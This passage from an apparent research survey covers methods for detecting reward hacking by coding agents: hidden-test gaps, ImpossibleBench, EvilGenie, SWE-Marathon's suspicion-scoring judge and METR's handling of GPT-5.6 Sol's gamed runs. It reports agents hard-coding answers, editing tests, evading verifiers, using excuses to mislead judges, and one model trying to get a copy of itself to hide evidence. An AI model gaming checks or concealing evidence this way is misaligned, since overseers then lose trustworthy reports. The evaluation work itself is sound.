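The agents' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the people directing them. Faulkner decided the architecture of vinext and regularly corrected the agent. Carlini redesigned the tests, and Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Cursor's engineers could not steer a run once it had started, but they revised the instructions between runs. A different engineer might have got a much better or worse program from the same model, so these projects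 can't be used to rank models.

Finally, the people who read the logs often also built the program or sell the model. Carlini and Sumner both reported faults in their own projects, but outsiders can't check what they missed without seeing the record too. Publishing the code and its history helps. Within a week of Lin's first post, embedding-shapes had searched FastRender's commits for a version that compiled, and Willison had built and run the browser.

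## Comparing visible and hidden tests, spring 2026

Reading the code and watching the agents take too long for every program. A faster check is to write two sets of tests, show the agent only one, and compare its scores on both. Two benchmarks from spring 2026 use this idea. SpecBench reports the difference between the two scores as a measure of gaming. MirrorCode uses hidden tests to deny credit to programs that only return the answers to the visible tests.

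### How SpecBench measures the gap

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, the agent gets a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and visible tests. The tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference version is about 1,500 lines, to the 110,000-line operating system kernel. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

Each visible test checks a single feature. For the SQL database, one test joins two tables and another groups rows. The hidden tests combine these features, for example in a query that joins employees to departments, groups the result by department and then filters the groups. Zhao and colleagues say that the hidden tests add no requirements, because the specification already says that the features must work together. They also wrote a reference version of each program that passes both sets, which shows that a perfect score is possible. They define the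 gap as

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The SQL database whose separate handlers could not work together scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden tests, a gap of 65 points. The "compiler" that looked up stored outputs scored 97% and 0%, a gap of 97 points. The real compiler that AIDE passed over scored 53% and 43%, a gap of 10 points.

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source harness OpenCode with several other models. Their roughly 2,000 runs cost nearly $39,000.

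### What the agents scored

They report that every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, though some programs, such as the real compiler, fell well short. The visible scores therefore hardly distinguished the models, while the hidden scores varied widely.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores, and even the strongest had some gap. But when every visible score is close to 100%, the gap is roughly 100 minus the hidden score. We would then expect weaker models to have larger gaps even if no agent gamed the tests, because weaker models pass fewer hidden tests.

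The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. That would add up to about 50 points between the shortest and longest programs. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But the fit had an R² of only 0.21, which means that length accounted for about a fifth of the variation, too little to predict the gap for a particular project.

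Zhao and colleagues suggest that connections between features increase faster than the number of features, so tests of single features miss more as a program grows. Their visible test suites also didn't grow with the programs. The short tasks have an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long tasks have 54 for 45,600 lines, or about a ninth as many tests per line. This thinner testing may explain part of the trend, which might be weaker if evaluators wrote more tests for larger programs.

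### How the search affects the gap

Besides AIDE, Zhao and colleagues ran the agents inside two simpler search programs. Linear keeps revising one program and submits the last version, while Autoresearch also revises one program but submits the version with the best visible score. None of the three consistently produced a smaller gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points with each. Codex's gap was largest with Autoresearch, and OpenCode's was largest with AIDE.

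In the worst selection error, AIDE chose the stored answers over the real compiler. Three of the four researchers who reported this had helped develop AIDE.

Still, choosing the attempt with the best visible score usually helps. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. For 21 of the tasks, it used the same formula to score the finished work on the cases the agent had and on hidden ones. The attempt with the best visible score beat a random attempt by an average of 6.4 points on the hidden cases, about half the gain from choosing by hidden score. On the eight software tasks it was only about a third, because many attempts passed every visible check and then failed on the hidden cases. An evaluator choosing between versions should probably still use the visible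 scores, but shouldn't trust the winner's visible score.

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap in SpecBench after each search step. More search did not remove it, and in several settings the most severe gaps grew as the search went on. A longer search gives an agent more chances to improve the program, but also to find a version that only looks better.

Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study as an appendix, and it shows a similar trend. Agents tried to speed up routines that run on graphics processors. They saw how fast each routine ran by itself, while the researchers measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the routine got faster but the training did not, which happened in 73.8% of cases. The difference between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

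This definition may count real improvements as gaming. If a routine takes 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

The same study tested whether reward hacking would fall if the agent reviewed its own work for signs of gaming whenever its visible score improved. The rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics routines but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems.

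### Showing agents richer tests

If agents fail the hidden tests because they have never seen features combined, showing them some combinations should help. Zhao and colleagues tested this by first giving agents only single-feature tests, then adding tests that combine features, and finally adding combination tests about as hard as the hidden ones. They kept the hidden tests the same throughout.

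The results were mixed. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points when agents saw combined tests. On the C compiler, it rose by 25 points. On several other tasks, it barely moved. (The 35 here is a gap, and has nothing to do with the hidden pass rate of 35% in the earlier SQL example.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that can build the system but lacks the feedback it needs. They think more tests may not help, and can even do harm, when the features are hard to combine. This is plausible, but they did not separately measure which tasks the agents could do, so the explanation would fit almost any mixture of results.

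The fall on the SQL task is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the task has only 11 hidden tests. Each is worth 9 points, so for a single program the whole improvement would amount to about three tests. Adding hard tests to the visible suite can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score. Suppose a program passes all 20 single-feature tests and 40% of the hidden tests, for a gap of 60 points. The evaluator then adds 20 combined tests to the visible suite, and the program passes 8 of them. The visible score falls to 28 out of 40, or 70%, and the gap falls to 30 points, although the program is unchanged. Evaluators who try this remedy should check whether the hidden score has risen.

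That effect can't explain the C compiler, where the gap rose. Zhao and colleagues say that the larger set of tests imposed conflicting requirements on tightly coupled code. The tests can't conflict, since the reference compiler passes all of them, but in such code a change that fixes one test may well break another. Chance could also explain part of the rise, since AIDE's gaps on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points and a few unusual runs could move the average a long way.

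Other studies suggest that what the tests cover matters more than how often the agent runs them. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible tests failed hidden ones. In one setting, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests. Allowing more revisions would not have helped, because the visible tests had revealed no errors.

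Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on finished projects and told some of them to keep the original unless a change scored better on the visible tests. These agents resubmitted their work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but scored no better on the hidden tests. In nearly nine out of ten projects that got worse during the extra hour, the visible score had stayed the same or risen.

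### What else can cause a gap

Zhao and colleagues argue that an honestly built program should pass both suites, because the specification requires everything that the hidden tests check. They conclude that a gap between the scores means the agent has gamed the visible tests at the expense of the specification. But a clear requirement can still be hard to meet. An agent that does its best on the SQL database may get each feature to work and fail to connect them, and the gap would then reflect a lack of ability.

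A third set of tests would help to separate these explanations. The evaluator could write new tests of single features, similar to the visible ones, and keep them hidden too. The gap would then have two parts:

visible − combined = (visible − new single-feature) + (new single-feature − combined).

SpecBench lacks a third set of tests, new ones that each cover a single feature as the visible tests do. The drop in score from the visible tests to these new tests would measure how closely the program fits the tests the agent saw, and the further drop to the combined tests would measure how much trouble it has when features interact. The stored-answer compiler would fail almost all the new single-feature tests, so nearly all of its 97-point gap would come from fitting the visible tests. The SQL database would probably pass most of them, because its handlers work individually, so most of its 65-point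 gap would come from combining features.

In Cole and colleagues' benchmark, the size of the gap depended heavily on the choice of hidden cases. The gap averaged 18 points overall, 10.6 on tasks where the visible and hidden cases were of the same kind, and 23.8 where they differed by design. In one task, agents had to write a program that detects faulty bearings from their vibrations, even on machines absent from the visible data. Every submission got a perfect score on the visible data, but the average gap was 67 points, most of which probably reflects how different the new machines were.

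Cole and colleagues say that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting, their term for fitting the visible cases too closely. Where they can, they compare it with the gap for a good reference design. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was about 11 points larger than that of the best known designs (95% confidence interval 2 to 19). About half of the excess was related to building size, which carried more weight in the hidden cases. That leaves perhaps 5 points that might come from overfitting. SpecBench's reference programs can't serve as a baseline like this because Zhao and colleagues made sure the programs passed every test.

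Deliberate exploits were rare in both benchmarks. In SpecBench, failures to combine features or handle unusual cases were far more common. Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%, but 134 of 896 attempts at the software tasks, or 15%, passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. Most large gaps between visible and hidden scores must therefore have a cause other than deliberate exploits.

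Agents don't seem to anticipate these failures. Cole and colleagues had each model read the record of its own run and predict the scores. The models expected an average gap of 5.5 points and overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. It calls a pass "unearned" if the program didn't properly solve the task. It calls an unearned pass a violation only if there is also evidence of how the agent got around the task, that it meant to, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. The stored-answer compiler would probably be a violation if its score had counted as a pass, but the SQL database would not.

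A large gap may still be a reason to look for gaming. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of machine-learning tasks, found much larger gaps in runs that a model judged to be reward hacking than in other runs. But most of those other runs also did slightly worse on hidden data, and the judge could see the hidden scores, so the result doesn't independently confirm that the gap detects gaming.

### An independent test of Claude's C compiler

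Zhao and colleagues also ran their compiler tests on the C compiler that Carlini's agents had built. The compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. This gap can't come from fitting SpecBench's visible tests, because nobody had used SpecBench to develop the compiler. The median gap for AIDE's runs on the same task was 55 points.

The hidden tests included 88 that combine features, 150 from GCC's torture suite, and 61 with invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Claude's compiler did well on the valid programs, passing over 97% of the combined tests, but it accepted many of the invalid ones. For example, it compiled a program that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters, and another that declared the same variable twice. The torture suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output, so it would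 not have revealed these faults.

The overall score implies that the compiler failed 50 hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues say it passes the whole torture suite, and it can have failed at most two of the combined tests, so it must have accepted at least 48 of the 61 invalid programs. We can estimate from these figures how its gap would change with a different set of hidden tests.

| Hidden tests included | Passed | Hidden score | Gap in points |
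|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 299 | 249 | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| All except the 150 torture tests | 99 of 149 | 66% | 31 |
| All except the 61 invalid programs | At least 236 of 238 | At least 99% | About −1 to −2 |

We could leave out the torture tests because the agents had worked on that suite, so it was not really hidden from this compiler. We could also leave out the invalid programs because they check something that the visible tests apparently don't cover at all, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe the hidden tests as combinations of features that the agent has already seen. The same compiler has a gap of 31 points or none, depending on which tests we include.

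Zhao and colleagues conclude that reward hacking also occurs when people guide the agents, and that the gap comes from the structure of the test suite. The evidence supports the second conclusion much better than the first. The compiler lacks checks that its developers' tests did not require, but nothing suggests that the agents gamed SpecBench's tests. Zhao and colleagues also say that the agents developed the compiler against only the torture suite, but Carlini reported using other suites and real programs, including Linux.

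The compilers also show that a small gap doesn't prove quality. Codex's real compiler had a gap of 10 points, smaller than the 14.5 points for Claude's compiler, but it passed only 43% of the hidden tests, while Claude's passed 83.3%. A compiler that failed every test would have a gap of zero. Anyone who reports the gap should therefore also report the visible and hidden scores. Zhao and colleagues caution that even a program with no gap may fail in ways that their hidden tests don't cover.

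### MirrorCode: copying a program's behaviour

MirrorCode avoids some of these problems by giving the agent a working program to copy. The research organization Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which also funded it. Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode* on 10 April. The full version followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists.

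The agent gets documentation, a set of visible tests, and the original program, which it can run on any input to see the output. It can't read the source code or use the internet. If it is unsure how the program should handle an empty file, for example, it can try one. This makes the hidden tests fairer than tests that rely on a written specification, because the agent can discover the right answer to any of them.

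Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of each program's tests. To pass a test, the new program must match the original's output exactly, including error messages, and to solve a task it must pass every test. An agent could use the original to fill a table with the answers to the visible tests, as Codex did with the compiler already on its machine. Such a table would pass about 66% of the tests on average, but it could never solve a task. SpecBench would give the same table a high visible score and a large gap.

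Epoch AI also guarded against other kinds of gaming. An agent might write a program that just calls the original, so scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't have the original. The agent can't reach that system to alter the scorer. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current version of the harness.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. All the models could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, but none solved any of the largest tasks. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so an average pass rate would have made many of these programs look almost finished.

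The rule that every test must pass can also seem too strict. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives the example of gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI thinks a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, but under the rule they did not solve the task. The failure matters only if the owner needs that command.

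*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark from Meta, shows agents no tests. It asks them to rebuild each of 200 programs from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Without visible tests, agents have none to memorize, but evaluators can't calculate the gap between visible and hidden test scores.

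The same model solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks. The difference may come from the programs themselves, from the visible tests that MirrorCode's agents can use to check their work, or from their much larger budgets. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench, while a single 19-day run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600. Solve rates from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

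Neither hidden tests nor the gap between visible and hidden test scores can show whether a model remembered a program from its training data, because remembered code would pass both kinds of test. Most of MirrorCode's targets are open source, so the models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember. It concludes that memorization doesn't explain most of the results, but it can't rule out that memorization helped.

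## Combining checks and reading the agent's record, 2025 to 2026

A gap between visible and hidden scores can come from gaming, but also from bugs or harder hidden tests. To measure gaming itself, researchers need tasks on which they can recognize it, and several groups began building such tasks in late 2025. In 2026, longer benchmarks began to combine several kinds of check and to use a model to read the record of each run.

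### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that no correct program can pass. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. For example, a function that counts certain integers should return 2 for a given input, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different answer for the same input. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate is the rate at which it games the tests.

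Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran these tests on the human fix and on the unchanged code, and removed any task where either one passed, which left 349. They also altered 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style programming problems, but had no standard solutions to check them against. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

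GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed the tests mainly by editing them. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that detected a particular test.

Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code for particular tests. Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average pass rate across all models on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average gaming rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

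The wording of the instructions sometimes mattered more than access. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% with the loosest instructions to 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues got a larger drop there when they let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option reduced honest performance only slightly, so it seems worth including in most harnesses.

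These rates don't show how often an agent games a task that it could solve honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studies that question separately, using multi-step tasks that have both an honest solution and a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in a task so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used one. It is also debatable whether every pass in *ImpossibleBench* is bad behaviour. A programmer might want an obviously wrong test corrected, although these agents were explicitly told to leave the tests alone.

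### Hidden tests, edited files and model judges

The last objection comes from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which compared three ways of detecting gaming on mostly solvable problems. It gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

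Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice. On the other 145 problems, no agent clearly gamed the tests more than about 2% of the time. Much of the gaming an evaluator finds may therefore be a reaction to bad tests, so it makes sense to repair the tests before comparing agents.

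Hidden tests were useful but imprecise for detecting gaming. Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Human readers found that seven of them had gamed the tests and three used a heuristic, a shortcut that works for many inputs but isn't a general solution. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic programs, all from Claude Code, passed both the visible and hidden tests because the original problem's tests covered its inputs poorly. Some agents hard-coded too few answers to pass even the visible tests, so a search limited to programs that passed those tests would have missed them.

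The check for edited test files flagged only Gemini CLI. In at least five runs, Gemini deleted the testing script after its program had passed, and in one other run it edited the script. The program was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues think that Gemini had learned to clean up test files it had created. The check found no inflated scores in this experiment, but it would have caught most of the gaming by Claude models in *ImpossibleBench*.

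The third method was a model judge, which read the problem and the final program and classified the program as gaming, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known gaming. Gabor and colleagues call such judges highly effective, but the 308 programs they used to compare judges included only 12 known cases of gaming. Their tables imply that four or five of those were on unambiguous problems. A judge that missed 40% of gaming would still catch all of four cases about one time in eight. GPT-5 missed two of the full 12, both on a problem with an incorrect test. The researchers also read few of the programs that no method had flagged, so their count would leave out most gaming that escaped all three methods.

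*ImpossibleBench* provides much larger samples, since every pass is a known case of gaming. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86–89% of 193 gamed runs on the contest problems, but only 42–65% of 2,371 gamed runs on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. In one missed run, the task was to stop a database tool from using outdated setting names. The altered test required the tool to prefer an outdated name. The agent complied and described this as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. A judge that does well on short programs may miss half the gaming in large ones.

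### Six kinds of verifier in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon*, published in June 2026, combines these methods on much larger projects. Each of its 20 tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and agents get between two and ten hours. Two tasks follow projects from early 2026. One is to write a C compiler in Rust, as Carlini's agents did, and the other is to rebuild Next.js on Vite, as Faulkner did. Faulkner reported interface coverage, while the benchmark installs the agent's version of Next.js in several test sites and requires it to pass all 370 browser tests.

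Most tasks come with visible tests or other feedback, but the score depends on stricter hidden checks. The benchmark's designers considered hiding everything but thought that agents working for hours without feedback would need over-specific instructions. The compiler task, for example, has more than 780 visible tests and a further suite that the agent never sees. The verifier also checks that the submitted program is a compiler and not a table of answers or a wrapper around GCC.

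The hidden checks fall into six families, and many tasks use more than one:

- large test suites, with up to tens of thousands of checks
- comparison with an existing program's behaviour
- limits on speed or other performance, which apply only if the results are correct
- repeatable runs on inputs that the agent has not seen
- audits for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the original program
- an agent that operates the finished application in a browser

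Each family covers a weakness of another. The audits, for instance, catch submissions that match the original program only because they secretly call it.

The designers accepted a task only if a human-written reference solution passed and an agent that did nothing failed, so that the starter project alone earned no credit. A verifier that met both conditions might still accept unfinished or gamed programs, so the designers also ran a few strong agents on each task and read the logs. They then told other agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work. These agents found 12 exploits, which the designers fixed before release.

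Three of the web applications have two required stages, automated tests and a browser session, and the score is the lower of the two results. In an imitation of the chat program Slack, for example, the server passed the automated tests, but the browser agent found that users couldn't get past the registration window. If the tests score 1 and the interface scores 0, an average would give this unusable program half marks, while the lower result gives it zero. The disadvantage of using the lower result is that good test results can't compensate for a mistake by the browser agent.

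### Suspicion scores

The designers ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 runs. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. A model judge then examined every run, including the agent's commands, the submitted files and the verifier's output, and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means honest work. A score of about 0.3 marks the first step towards an exploit, such as opening a solution file or drafting a way around the verifier. A score of 0.85 or higher means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass.

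| Tier | Condition | Runs | Share of 1,300 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attempt | Suspicion of at least 0.3 | 179 | 13.8% |
| Exploit | Suspicion of at least 0.85 | 132 | 10.2% |
| Successful exploit | Suspicion of at least 0.85, and the verifier accepted the work | 0 | 0% |

Each tier includes the one below it, so in 47 runs the agent began something suspicious but didn't submit a bypass. The verifier alone would have recorded those runs as ordinary failures. It would also have recorded any successful exploit as an ordinary pass, which is the main reason to read the agent's record.

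The rates differed widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% of 200 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and none of 100 for MiniMax M2.7. The harness seems to matter too. In an analysis of failed runs on ten of the tasks, gaming accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness, but 24% in OpenAI's Codex. The tasks also matter, since only 10 of the 20 had any submitted bypass. An evaluator who quotes one of these rates should therefore say which harness and tasks it came from.

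*SWE-Marathon* describes its rates as lower bounds because the judge can find only gaming that leaves a trace in the record or sets off one of the verifier's alarms. An agent that guesses what the hidden tests contain, or fits its code to the visible ones without saying so, may leave nothing to find. In *ImpossibleBench*, judges detected 42–65% of the gaming in large projects. If the *SWE-Marathon* judge caught the same share, the true share of runs with a bypass would be roughly 16% to 24%. That judge had more evidence to work with, so the true share may be lower. The rates are lower bounds only if the judge rarely flagged honest work, and *SWE-Marathon* does not report how often it did.

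The result that no bypass earned a reward needs the same caution. It covers only the bypasses that the judge identified, and the judge had access to the verifier's output. The judge probably recognized a bypass more easily when the verifier had already flagged it. Any bypass that both missed is counted as an honest success.

Partial scores can still reward gaming. Because so few runs solve a task, *SWE-Marathon* also reports the share of tests each run passed. A run that fails the anti-cheating checks gets a final score of zero but may keep a high partial score. Anyone who uses partial scores to follow progress should set the partial scores of such runs to zero as well.

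### FrontierSWE

Proximal Labs released FrontierSWE, a similar benchmark, in April 2026. It began with 17 open-ended tasks, such as making a compiler produce faster programs. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts the benchmark, reports in *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them. The company also helped design a task in which agents speed up part of a language model. The verifier compares the model's results on hidden inputs with those of a trusted version, and measures speed only if they match. Many agents found a way to make the code faster but could not keep its results accurate enough to pass.

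*SWE-Marathon* reports that FrontierSWE's developers saw agents evade verifiers and fetch the original software they were supposed to re-create. It also cites FrontierSWE as evidence that instructions against gaming become unreliable when agents work for hours. The sharp effect of wording that *ImpossibleBench* found on short contest problems may therefore not carry over to long projects.

The second version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, appeared in September 2026. It has 34 tasks, allows up to 20 hours for each and scores each result from 0 to 100%. The main figure is the average over five runs per task, and the leaderboard also shows the best and worst runs. With so few runs, a task's score can change considerably depending on how a gamed run is counted.

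### How to count a run that gamed the test

An evaluator who catches an agent gaming a task can count the run as a failure, drop it from the results or count it as a success. The choice made a very large difference when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

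| How METR counted gamed runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected more gaming from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts a run as gamed if the agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR normally treats gamed runs as failures, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest depends on which gamed runs METR caught. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the gamed runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was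 not far ahead of its competitors.

Dropping gamed runs can overstate the ability of an agent that games mainly on hard tasks. Suppose an agent honestly solves all 10 easy tasks in a test. Of the 10 hard ones, it solves 1, fails 3 and games 6. Its score is 11 out of 20, or 55%, if gamed runs count as failures, and 17 out of 20, or 85%, if they count as successes. If we drop them, it is 11 out of 14, or 79%. We can treat 79% as the agent's score for the whole test only if it would have solved the six gamed tasks at the same rate as the other 14, 10 of which were easy.

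Counting gamed runs as failures is probably the best rule for measuring how much usable work an agent delivers. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench chose it for their public rankings. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* gives gamed runs a score of zero, requires developers to submit the record of every passing run, and has a judge agent examine them all. Developers can challenge the judge's decisions. Examining only passing runs makes sense for a ranking, because failed runs already score zero, but a study of how common gaming is has to include failed runs too.

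The failure rule is less suitable for measuring what a model can do, because an agent that takes a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task without it. METR also notes that the wording of the task and instructions can affect how often agents game. If METR caught every gamed run, the model's time horizon without gaming should lie roughly between the lowest and highest figures, since each of those runs would have either succeeded or failed without the shortcut. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that range is too wide to be much use. It would be better to close the loophole and rerun those tasks. Until then, an evaluator can publish the number of gamed runs and the score under each rule.

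### Evidence the agent can alter

Researchers at Berkeley, cited in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, showed that gaming alone can produce near-perfect scores on some major benchmarks. One defence is to rely as little as possible on evidence the agent could have changed.

| Evidence | Can the agent alter it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Its summaries, code comments and written reasoning | Yes, it writes them | Judge the commands and the code instead |
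| Tests and testing scripts in its workspace | Yes, unless they are read-only | Score the work with fresh copies |
| Compilers and other tools on its machine | Often | Compare them with the originals before scoring |
| The harness's log of its commands | Not if the log is stored elsewhere | Keep the log off the agent's machine |
| Hidden tests | Not if they are stored elsewhere | Add them only after the agent has finished |

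The evidence has to stay out of the agent's reach until the score is final. Restoring fresh copies of the tests offers little protection if the submitted code then runs with permission to change files. Some agents in *SWE-Marathon* tried to exploit this, and other checks caught them. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented the exploits the judge identified, because they all took place on the agent's own machine.

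A log stored elsewhere reliably shows which commands the agent ran, but it also contains the agent's explanations of them, which can mislead a judge. The backward-compatibility excuse worked this way. An agent could even write instructions to the judge in the log, a risk that hidden tests largely avoid. The judge in *SWE-Marathon* was supposed to rely on what the code and commands did, regardless of what the agent claimed.

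An agent's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. One agent in *SWE-Marathon* wrote that it was not supposed to modify certain files, then described a loophole in the automated grading. This evidence may disappear if developers train models to produce innocent-looking reasoning, because the record would then become a target, as in Goodhart's law. METR therefore welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

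### What the checks cost

A single agent run in *SWE-Marathon* can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full set can cost tens of thousands. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, most of which were earlier parts of the conversation that the harness sent to the model again. The paper recommends the benchmark for occasional evaluations, since few developers could afford to run it after every change.

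Reading the records with a model is cheap by comparison. The agents wrote 192.7 million tokens in the 1,300 runs, or about 148,000 per run. At $5 per million tokens, the price that *SWE-Marathon* lists for input to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a judge could read an average run's tokens for about 75 cents. Reading the output of the agent's commands as well would raise the cost, perhaps several times over, but the total would usually still be small next to the cost of a long run. Gabor and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as a first filter to save on judging, but this would save little on projects of this size and would let through any heuristic that passes the hidden tests.

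People's time is probably the larger cost. Eleven people wrote the 20 tasks, and each task needed a working environment, visible feedback, a hidden verifier, a reference solution and a list of likely exploits. If the reference solutions took as long as the designers estimated an expert would need, writing them took at least 800 hours, though some may have started from existing projects. Other people reviewed the tasks and read the trial runs. The designers also search for exploits again as harnesses change, so the work continues after the benchmark's release.

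The judge's errors add work, because someone has to check the runs it flags. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which the model gamed 18 of 789 runs. METR's judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. At those rates, it would flag 15 of the 18 gamed runs and about 35 honest ones, so 70% of its flags would be false. If each takes a person 20 minutes to check, reviewing all 50 would take about 17 hours. An evaluator who scored every flagged run as zero without review would mostly penalise honest runs.

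Checking for missed gaming takes even longer, since it means reading runs that the judge labeled honest. If an evaluator reads 300 of these at random and finds no gaming, the true rate of gaming among all runs labeled honest is probably below 1%. Reading 300 runs at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, and a ten-hour run may well take longer to understand.

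## What stricter tests wrongly reject, 2026

Most of the checks described so far make it harder for bad work to pass, but a strict check can also fail good work. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and found many tests that rejected correct patches. These tests came from the programmers who wrote the original fixes, not from an effort to prevent gaming, and they often required details that an agent could only guess.

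### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 of 500 tasks (27.6%) that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

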